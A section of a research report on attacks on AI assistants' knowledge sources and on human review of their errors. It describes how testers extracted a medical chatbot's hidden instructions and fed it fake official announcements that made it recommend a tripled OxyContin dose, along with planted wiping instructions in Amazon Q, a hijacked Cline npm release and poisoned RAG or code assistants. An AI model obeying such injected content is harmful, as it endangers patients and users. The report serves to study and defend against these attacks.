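Doctronic, a New York company, runs an online clinic and a public medical chatbot. It also supplies the system in a Utah pilot that lets patients with chronic conditions renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. In January 2026 Mindgard, a British company that sells security tests for AI systems, tested the public chatbot. News reports did not always distinguish the chatbot from the Utah system. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) first describes the target as the system behind Utah's refill service, then explains that the tests used the public version.

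Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how testers first got the Doctronic chatbot to disclose its hidden instructions. They then typed in invented announcements from official-sounding health bodies, presented as news from after the model's training had ended. The chatbot accepted these and treated COVID-19 vaccines as suspended and methamphetamine as an unrestricted medicine. It also adopted 30 mg every 12 hours as the standard starting dose of the opioid OxyContin, three times the usual amount.

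Up to this point nobody had poisoned a knowledge source that other people use. The chatbot's own user typed the false announcements, and Mindgard acknowledges that it didn't alter the underlying knowledge base. The deception could still hurt someone who continued a conversation that another member of the household had prepared, but it couldn't reach strangers.

The note the chatbot wrote afterwards is more relevant. Before a video appointment, Doctronic summarises the chat for the doctor in the standard format for medical notes. In Mindgard's test, this note recommended the tripled dose as part of the treatment plan. The doctor would have seen what looked like the system's own assessment, with no sign that the dose came from the patient.

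Doctronic also stored the note and added it to the model's instructions in later chats as medical history, so the false dose reappeared in a new conversation without further manipulation. This resembles the attacks on agent memory, except that EHRAgent's users shared one memory, while a Doctronic note stays with one patient's account.

Mindgard requested no prescriptions and involved no real patients' consultations, so the test doesn't show how often a doctor would have noticed the dose. Mindgard points out that US doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person, but argues that the same method would work with other drugs.

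Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January, and an employee replied that she had passed them to an internal team. An automatic message closed the request two days later. Mindgard wrote back that the problem remained and it intended to publish, and another automatic message closed the request again. Mindgard published on 3 March.

### Doctronic's reply and the Utah pilot

The fullest reply appears in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026). Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, called the Utah system "structurally different" from the one Mindgard had tested. It gets the list of medicines from the patient's records, checks doses against outside clinical databases, and can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed. It covers 190 drugs and no controlled substances, so it can't renew OxyContin whatever appears in the chat. Outside Utah, a licensed doctor reviews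 every prescription.

Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, answered that his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed. Outsiders can therefore rely only on Doctronic's description and the assurances of the state's AI office, which had approved the pilot.

If the description is accurate, the attack Mindgard demonstrated would fail in Utah, because the system doesn't take the dose from the conversation. The safeguard depends on the patient's records and the clinical databases, and Mindgard tested neither. If someone altered the dose in the record, the system might follow all its rules and still renew the wrong dose, unless another check caught it.

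Records can also become misleading without an attacker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the chair of the state medical board, who often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed. The list of 190 drugs includes blood thinners, and a genuine prescription on file for one can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

In April, 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members signed a letter objecting to the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the department had earlier cited Doctronic's own data, in which the system's recommendations matched doctors' decisions in more than 99% of cases. Critics objected that this figure had not been peer reviewed.

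Even if the figure is correct, it presumably covers ordinary requests. Like the exam scores of Alber and colleagues' poisoned models, it is a poor guide to how the system would handle a false record.

By July, the head of Utah's AI office was describing the system as too cautious because it often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors. These referrals count somewhat in the system's favour, since they give doctors more chances to notice a bad record. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Doctronic and three other companies had pilots in the state and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

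### Wiping commands in Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025 a hacker altered the version of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The hacker added instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's computer, and Amazon included them in a public release. 404 Media first reported the case in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

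AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with broader permissions than it needed, in the build system for the extension's publicly available code. The hacker used the token to add the malicious code, and the release process included it automatically. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports the hacker's claim that the attack began on 13 July. Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July.

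The demonstrations above required the assistant to read a ticket, document or note from somebody else. In this case the instructions arrived inside the assistant's own software, so even a developer who avoided unfamiliar files would have received them.

The case counts as an incident because the altered software reached real users. According to AWS, it caused no harm because the malicious code contained a syntax error and couldn't run. The error, rather than a safeguard, therefore protected the users, although the hacker may have made it on purpose. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater".

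SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations. That is the total since the extension's launch and doesn't show how many people had the altered version.

AWS's first bulletin, on 23 July, described an attempted code change and said it had affected no end users. The 25 July version acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. AWS cancelled the exposed credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0, released a clean version and told customers to remove the old one. Kevin McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, noted that the hacker had reportedly wanted to test whether Amazon would admit the problem, and judged that it had failed the test.

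According to both versions of the bulletin, no customer suffered damage. But someone who read the first version could have concluded that the altered code never left Amazon, and might have kept it installed.

### The altered Cline package

Cline is another AI coding assistant. Developers can install one edition of it from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In the early morning of 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen access token to publish an unauthorised version on npm. Cline's own account, Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), describes a single change, an added script that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. OSV's security advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), gives the same cause.

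The altered package was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads and that Microsoft observed a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Probably fewer than 4,000 people were affected, because automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly.

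This is the only one of the five cases with confirmed consequences for users, and they were mild. Developers got a program they hadn't chosen, and any flaws in it could have given an attacker a new way to reach their computers. Neither Cline's post-mortem nor the advisory describes an attack on the model's answers. Cline's maintainers cancelled the token, released a clean version and changed how they publish to npm.

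The attacker may have obtained the token by manipulating a knowledge source. Cline used an AI assistant to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that a security researcher, Adnan Khan, had found that this assistant was vulnerable to prompt injection, and it presents the flaw and the stolen token as parts of one attack. If they were, the Cline incident is a real counterpart to the Supabase demonstration, with a bug report in place of the support ticket. This is plausible, but the flaw and the theft don't by themselves prove that one led to the other.

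### Why harm could go unrecorded

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a patient harmed because someone poisoned a medical assistant's knowledge source, or of a company that acted on a false figure because someone altered its data agent's documents. Both recorded incidents involved changes to software.

One explanation for the incident record is that such attacks are rare. An attacker who has broken into a company's systems can usually steal data or demand a ransom, which pays better than making an agent report a wrong revenue figure. Planting a false medical guideline may offer no profit at all. But the record would probably look much the same if a moderate number of attacks had succeeded.

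Software packages have version numbers, and anyone who kept a copy of an altered release can compare it with the previous one. That is how Cline's maintainers could identify a single added script. A column comment or a hospital guideline may have no such history, so the evidence of tampering may disappear if someone later corrects the text or the attacker restores the original.

To blame a wrong dose on a poisoned guideline, an investigator would need the text of the guideline as it stood that day, a record that the assistant had retrieved it, the assistant's answer, and proof that the doctor had relied on it. Without that evidence, a hospital would probably classify the case as an ordinary prescribing error. Supabase advises developers to log every query that passes through its MCP server, but those logs alone wouldn't preserve the documents' contents.

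A company that does find the cause may have no duty to publish it, and its first statement may be incomplete, as Amazon's was. Public registers don't fill this gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its monitor of AI incidents and hazards from news articles, so it can't include a harm that no journalist has reported. Its entry on Doctronic, *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* (2026), has a machine-written summary that describes doctors' worries but no injured patient. Academic surveys miss cases for a different reason. Chu acknowledges that the search for his survey of 116 papers systematically left out companies' security notices and professional testers' reports, where most of the cases above first appeared.

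An invented example illustrates how little the absence of recorded cases reveals. Suppose poisoned documents caused 200 false business figures in a year. People noticed one in ten of them, traced one in ten of those to the altered document, and published one in five of the traced cases. Each false figure then has a 0.2% chance of becoming public:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

The chance that none of the 200 becomes public is

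(1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ = 0.67

If there had been only two false figures, the chance of finding no public case would be 0.996, about one and a half times the chance with 200. Finding no public case is therefore weak evidence that the true number is small.

This matters in Utah, where Doctronic and the state's AI office see no reason to slow the pilot until real-world evidence shows harm, according to MedCity News. The pilot is better placed than most to produce such evidence because the state requires reports and doctors review the system's decisions in the first phase. However, Doctronic employs those doctors, and a reviewer who sees only the same altered record as the system may approve the same wrong renewal.

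## Whether people notice the errors, and what the errors cost

Companies and hospitals count on people to catch an assistant's mistakes. A developer reads the new code, a doctor weighs the advice, and an analyst looks at the number before it goes into a report. Their success depends on the kind of error as well as on the person.

### One error in each field

Suppose a code generator writes a function that encrypts customers' social security numbers with a key written into the program. The function encrypts and decrypts correctly, so it passes ordinary tests. But anyone who obtains the source code also has the key and can read all the numbers. The company can change the key once someone notices, but it can't take back data that a thief has already decrypted.

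The medical example is real but involves older software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a wrong reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. A second doctor can check the reading against the trace, and doctors can stop a blood thinner, but they can't undo a serious bleed it has caused.

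*SQLens* (2025), which presents a tool for finding mistakes in generated database queries, gives the example of a company with two tables named `dept` and `department`. Someone asks for average salaries by department, the model picks the wrong table, and the result looks as plausible as the right one. If managers use that result to set next year's pay, correcting the mistake means finding every budget that relied on it.

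| | Code generator | Medical assistant | Data agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the error visible in the output? | Only to someone who reads the code with security in mind | Sometimes, if the advice conflicts with what the doctor knows | Rarely, because the user may see only a number |
| Is there an independent check? | Security scanners, tests and a colleague's review | Examination, a repeat test, a pharmacist | A second query, if its author uses a different source for the definitions |
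| How far does one error spread? | To every copy of the program | To one patient, or to everyone a false guideline covers | To every report and decision that uses the figure |
| Can people undo it? | They can repair the code, but not recover stolen data | They can stop a treatment, but some injuries are permanent | They can correct the figure, but perhaps not the decision |

Doctors have one advantage over analysts in noticing errors, because they can get evidence from the patient that no attacker wrote. For example, a blood test can contradict an altered note. An analyst's only evidence about last quarter's sales, however, may be in the same database as the false definition of revenue.

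A single error can also do the most harm in medicine. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. The estimate covers errors from every cause, so it indicates how harmful a wrong diagnosis can be, but not how many errors AI assistants add.

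### Developers with a poisoned assistant

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) watched 30 professional developers at three companies write code. Twenty of them used an assistant built on CodeGen, a small, now-obsolete model. The researchers had secretly poisoned its training data so that ordinary terms in a request, such as "sql query", triggered insecure suggestions. The developers would have seen much the same code if it had come from a poisoned example in a knowledge source.

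Ten developers described what they wanted and received a whole snippet, as with today's code generators. Ten received completions for the line they were typing, and ten had no assistant. The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's IP address with an operating-system command. The table shows how many developers' code contained each weakness and, in brackets, the share who had accepted the poisoned suggestion.

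| Weakness | Whole snippets | Line completion | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Operating-system command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The SQL row shows why a high acceptance rate can mislead. Nine in ten developers accepted the poisoned suggestion, but nine in ten of those working without an assistant made the same mistake. In the other rows, the snippet group did far worse than the group without an assistant.

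It is unclear how much of that difference the poisoning caused, because no group used an unpoisoned assistant. Models of that period often wrote insecure code without being attacked. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, were vulnerable. Their own experiment is stronger evidence that developers seldom catch insecure suggestions than that poisoning makes code much less secure.

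Most of the developers checked whether the code worked and then submitted it. One security expert tried to create a random encryption key but got errors, ran short of time and accepted the fixed key. Another, also short of time, used a suggested key because it resolved an error message about length.

Security expertise did not clearly protect developers. Twelve of the 30 developers worked in security, four in each group. None of the eight security experts with an assistant used a secure key, while two of the twelve other developers with an assistant did. On command injection, two of the four experts in the snippet group wrote code that the researchers counted as secure, compared with one of the six others. The experts' count may be too high, because one expert's fix blocked only two special characters and an attacker could use others. Groups of four are too small to show that expertise made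 things worse, and many of these experts didn't know much about encryption.

### More code for each reviewer

In most software companies, the developer is the first to check the code, and a colleague then reviews the pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI.

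By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025. Total pull requests grew even more, 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

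If the starting shares also describe early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold:

(3.1 × 0.32) / 0.11 ≈ 9

By the same calculation, the number with a written human comment grew by about two thirds. The amount of careful review therefore rose, but it stayed far below what the volume required.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. These figures are reassuring about faults that break a program, but much less so about a missing security check, because developers have no reason to reverse a change until someone finds the weakness. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents.

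Evidence from public projects is mixed on whether people review AI-assisted code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people running many agents, the rate was already only about 50% before such tools were in use, and it then fell below 30%.

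*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got such changes approved faster than core members did. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. Both findings can be true if many changes get no review and the rest get a slightly more thorough one. None of these studies planted a weakness to see whether reviewers would find it.

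### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group they were marking then scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence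 interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

The 14 points are an average over all six cases, including three with sound advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, and only the physicians who looked at the advice, the loss among them was roughly

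14.0 × (6 / 3) / 0.70 = 40 points

This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the published average understates what happened when a physician read a wrong recommendation.

The Pakistani trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from good advice that the second group didn't get. But wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a different study in which wrong AI advice pushed the diagnostic accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals below their baseline.

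A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make physicians more selective about which AI advice they followed. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that combined the judgements of three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

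The traffic light helps only if the other models disagree with the mistake. They might well disagree if someone has altered only the recommendation. If someone has altered the patient's notes, all three models would presumably read the same false detail and could approve the wrong answer.

Showing users the reasoning behind an AI recommendation may not help them much in catching errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

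### When a citation seems to support the mistake

Assistants that use retrieval often show their sources so that readers can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use these citations. Their assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

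CORA raised physicians' accuracy overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

Trusting an answer that has a supporting citation is reasonable as long as the library is reliable. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. Poisoning exploits this trust because the attacker writes the document to support the wrong answer, so even a physician who checks the source will find support for that answer.

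These numbers give a first estimate of the middle factor in the formula for patient harm, the probability that someone acts on a harmful output. The estimate is 15/23, or 0.65, when a citation seemed to support the mistake, and 2/25, or 0.08, when none did. With so few cases, the true probabilities could be quite different, but the gap between the two estimates is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause is less certain because Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which wrong answers came with convincing citations. A physician who already found an answer persuasive may have been more willing to see support for it. CORA also made these errors without anyone planting a document. An experiment that inserted false guidelines at random would settle both points.

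### How far experience helps

In several studies, experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

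*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger effect of training among radiology residents judging written breast-imaging cases. More advanced residents had about a tenth the odds of being swayed (odds ratio 0.09). But only 20 residents took part, and the researchers want a larger study to confirm the result.

Junior doctors may also benefit most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions markedly reduced this improvement. A hospital that let only specialists use the assistant would avoid some of the risk but lose much of the benefit.

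People's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether they are right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the support tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't follow the tool's accuracy. They were somewhat more confident with the tool than without it, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

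The security experts probably differed from the radiologists because their experience fit the task less closely. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms has practised the judgement needed to assess the AI's suggestion, whereas a security specialist who analyses finished programs may seldom have had to choose an encryption mode.

### Analysts and the quietly wrong query

There is less evidence on databases. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who know SQL and identifies whether users catch a "quietly wrong query" as the main unanswered question. It proposes deliberately inserting such queries and counting how many users accept them, much as the medical trials did with wrong diagnoses.

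The participants in that study could read the SQL query, but *SQLucid* (2024) points out that text-to-SQL systems mainly serve people who can't, and who therefore need another way to check the result.

Earlier experiments tested aids for finding and repairing wrong queries. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) sorted models' mistakes into 48 types and tested several kinds of aid with 26 people. All the aids had clear limits on complex tasks. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), users saw each step of the query in ordinary language and could edit the wrong one. This helped them find mistakes, but they struggled when several tables had a column with the same name. The salary example has a similar problem, since a user who reads that the query used the `department` table cannot tell that `dept` was the right one.

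The models in these experiments are out of date, but people probably still find it about as hard to judge a query they didn't write. Explanations help most when the query departs from what the user meant. They might also expose a crude attack, because an analyst who reads that the agent multiplied revenue by 1.5 is likely to ask why. But if a false rule counted refunded orders as revenue, the explanation would describe the rule accurately and it would still look like normal accounting.

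### Planted errors and ordinary ones

Only the developer study used a poisoned assistant. In the medical trials, the researchers either altered the advice directly or waited for the model to make its own mistakes, and the database studies used ordinary model errors. The results should still carry over to errors caused by manipulated sources when people can judge those errors from their own knowledge, because a doctor who reads a wrong dose sees the same words whether the model made a mistake or someone altered its source.

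Findings on how well people notice ordinary errors apply less well to errors from manipulated sources when the reader has to look something up to check the answer. A doctor who opens a sound guideline can find that the assistant misread it, but a poisoned guideline would match the assistant's mistake.

Repeating a question is also a weaker safeguard against errors from manipulated sources. Models often make ordinary errors inconsistently, so asking twice can reveal them. Amin found that the same question about company directors got a false answer on some attempts but not others. But if an agent reads a false definition every time, it will tend to give everyone the same wrong figure, and two analysts who compare their results may take the agreement as proof that the figure is correct.

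Errors were also more common in these experiments than they would be in a hospital assistant with a few poisoned entries. Half the cases in the two physician trials contained an error, as did 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. The hospital assistant would be right nearly all the time, so its users might stop checking. However, people in an experiment have no real patient to protect and often work against the clock, so they may check less than they would at work.

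Existing studies probably underestimate how often people would be fooled by a poisoned source that seems to support its own false claim, but they may overestimate how often people would be fooled by a crude error that contradicts what any professional knows.

### Evidence that professional review works

The best evidence that doctors keep their own judgement comes from a trial in ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. If the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, the notes should have differed. A classification program could barely tell them apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

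This result shows that doctors didn't routinely defer to the chatbot, but it leaves open how they would handle a convincing mistake. The researchers had not made the chatbot give wrong advice, and a doctor who accepted an occasional false detail would hardly change the overall pattern.

In the dermatology study, the assistant led physicians from a wrong answer to a right one 110 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. The physicians also resisted nearly all of its unsupported mistakes, which shows that they weren't accepting everything it produced.

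One developer who received whole snippets noticed during the second task that starting with the tool kept her from considering other solutions. She did her last task, the command task, without the tool and wrote secure code. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, and a doctor in a clinic usually meets the patient before reading any summary. Forming a view first seems a sensible precaution, although none of these studies tested it directly. It didn't stop the dermatologists from abandoning 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation appeared to contradict them.

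Independent checking also takes time, which the assistant was supposed to save. In a randomised trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians managed patients' care better with GPT-4 but took longer. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in charge relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

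## Measured effects of defences

Developers can protect an assistant at five stages, from when someone adds material to its knowledge source to when a user sees the answer. Most defences work better against one kind of corruption than another. The attacks on the Databricks agent, for example, suggested that rules can forbid harmful actions more easily than they can detect false definitions.

| Stage | Examples of defences | Against false content | Against prompt injection |
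|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the source | Limits on who can write, review of changes | Helps if the reviewer can recognise the error | Helps unless someone has disguised the instructions |
| What the retriever fetches | A second clean source, filters on search scores | Helps in part | Helps in part |
| How the model weighs it | Comparing the answers from separate documents | Helps while most documents are sound | Helps while most documents are sound |
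| What the system may do | Permissions, fixed plans | Limits the damage but leaves the wrong answer | Blocks many harmful actions |
| What comes out | Code scanners, a second source | Helps if the check has independent information | Helps if the damage shows in the output |

### What enters the source

Companies can limit who writes to a knowledge source and have someone review the changes. A reviewer will probably catch an instruction to a chatbot more easily than a wrong dose, because the instruction looks out of place in a medical guideline. Automatic review has a mixed record. Of the two filters on hospital-agent memory described earlier, one let nothing through and the other let through mostly poisoned entries.

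Adding sound material also helps if it concerns the questions the attacker targets. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that attack success rates fell consistently when relevant text was added to its test databases. A hospital's medical assistant should therefore be harder to mislead about a drug if its database holds several independent guidelines on that drug instead of one.

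### What the retriever fetches

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary design choices affect poisoning. They built 432 systems, one for each combination of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, two models, three database arrangements and four ways of splitting documents. For each of 100 matched pairs of questions, a model wrote a passage promoting a wrong answer.

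The table shows how much each change raises or lowers the attack success rate on average, in percentage points, with the other settings held equal. It compares the other two retrievers with BM25, which counts shared words.

| Change to the system | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| A model with 120 billion parameters (gpt-oss-120b) in place of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 |
| Retriever that follows links between documents | −14.3 |
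| Retriever that compares meanings | −7.3 |
| Adding a second, clean database | −4.4 |
| Poisoning that second database too | +6.2 |

Adding a clean second database to a poisoned one reduced attack success by 4.4 points. Poisoning the second database as well raised it by 6.2 points, to 1.8 points above the rate with a single poisoned database. The share of correct answers rose by 6.0 points with a clean second database and fell by 6.6 when the attacker poisoned that one too. The second database was a copy of the first, so a clean copy doubled the genuine text competing with the poison, but a poisoned copy doubled the poison as well. Searching a backup of a poisoned store alongside the original therefore gives a company no protection against the attack.

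Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance that a poisoned passage reached the context by about 9 percentage points. In the *PoisonedRAG* tests, retrieving more passages weakened the attack once their number exceeded the number of planted texts, so the best number to retrieve depends on how many poisoned texts the store holds. Pereira and colleagues found that the way documents were split hardly mattered, but they tried only two similar chunk lengths and two similar overlaps.

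The advantage over BM25 may not apply to other attacks, because each planted passage opened with the question, which suits a retriever that counts words, as BM25 does. In the ReposVul experiments on code, where attackers used real vulnerable functions, BM25 returned poisoned entries far less often than a retriever that compares meanings.

How well filters on search scores work depends heavily on the number of poisoned passages. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that measure the spread of the retrieved passages' scores, and set them to flag about 1% of clean requests. With one poisoned passage among five, two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA replies that contained the attacker's answer. With five poisoned passages, they caught none of 96 such replies, probably because a single planted passage stands out from the genuine ones, while five planted passages all score about the same.

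### Tracking untrusted data inside the database

Database permissions determine who may read a table. Data flow control adds rules about what the database may derive from the table's rows. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose using it against prompt injection by giving every row a mark that records whether it has passed a check. Rows written by users and agents start out unchecked. When an agent sends a query, software rewrites it so that the database traces which rows contribute to each line of the result. A line stays only if

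checked(i) = true for every row i that contributes to it

The database filters out unchecked rows, so the model never reads their text. The agent can still write any query, and the defence doesn't depend on it recognising an attack.

The cost can be high. In an invented example, an agent asks for the average rating of each product. Each product has 50 reviews, and 1% of all reviews are unchecked. The chance that a product has no unchecked review is

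0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61

About four products in ten would disappear from the result, even though an average rating can't contain an instruction. Summers and colleagues call the rule conservative and suggest that later versions could remove only the offending rows, which would keep the products but change their averages slightly.

The mark is only as reliable as the check behind it, and a program that searches for suspicious wording may catch a planted instruction but will miss a false price. Other rules can restrict how the database calculates a figure. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a tax agent that may deduct no more than half the cost of a meal, whatever query it writes. A company could presumably turn its definition of revenue into a similar rule, which would stop an agent from applying a forged definition it had read. Such rules go further than ordinary permissions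 can, but anyone who could alter a rule could also alter the figures.

Tests of data flow control inside databases mainly measured speed. Summers and Wu found almost no average slowdown on a standard set of queries across five database engines. Recording the full origin of every result can make queries more than 10,000 times slower, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), and data flow control avoids this by rewriting queries. In another test, 30% of 1,000 updates broke a rule about the order of steps in a business process. The database rules and GPT-5.2 both stopped every invalid update, but the rules were about 100 times faster.

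These results don't show how many attacks the method would stop. The method also examines one query at a time, so untrusted text could still reach the model through a series of queries that each look acceptable.

### Comparing documents before answering

Some defences have the model answer from each document separately and then compare the answers, so that one poisoned document can't influence how the model reads the others. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that also uses each document's search ranking.

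A second model marks every pair of answers that contradict each other. A program then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict, and the first model writes its reply from that group alone. If two groups are equally large, the program picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. For example, if three of five documents give a maximum dose of 10 mg and the other two give 40 mg, the program keeps only the three that give 10 mg.

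The table shows the share of Natural Questions that GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, answered correctly when given ten documents. In the last two columns, one of the ten documents contained a planted instruction. Of the other defences in the table, RobustRAG combines keywords from separate answers, AstuteRAG handles conflicts between sources, and InstructRAG instructs the model to reason about which passages are useful.

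| Defence | No attack | Highest-ranked document altered | Lowest-ranked document altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| InstructRAG | 54.8% | 49.4% | 38.8% |
| AstuteRAG | 59.0% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG hardly reduced performance when there was no attack and prevented most of the loss when there was one. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false content. ReliabilityRAG also performed better than RobustRAG on long answers. Without an attack, biographies written by GPT-4o-mini scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG, whose keywords omit much of the original text.

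If the second model judged every contradiction correctly, the program would keep exactly the genuine documents as long as the attacker had altered fewer than half. For a model that makes mistakes, the proof holds only if the attacker has altered at most a fifth. The model used was right about 91% of the time on ordinary sentence pairs and 70% of the time on deliberately difficult ones.

Comparing sources suits factual questions that several independent sources answer, but many requests to the assistants in the earlier sections have no majority of sources to rely on. A company may have only one document that defines revenue. Two functions for downloading log files may not contradict each other even if one omits a security check.

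### Fewer endorsements, vaguer answers

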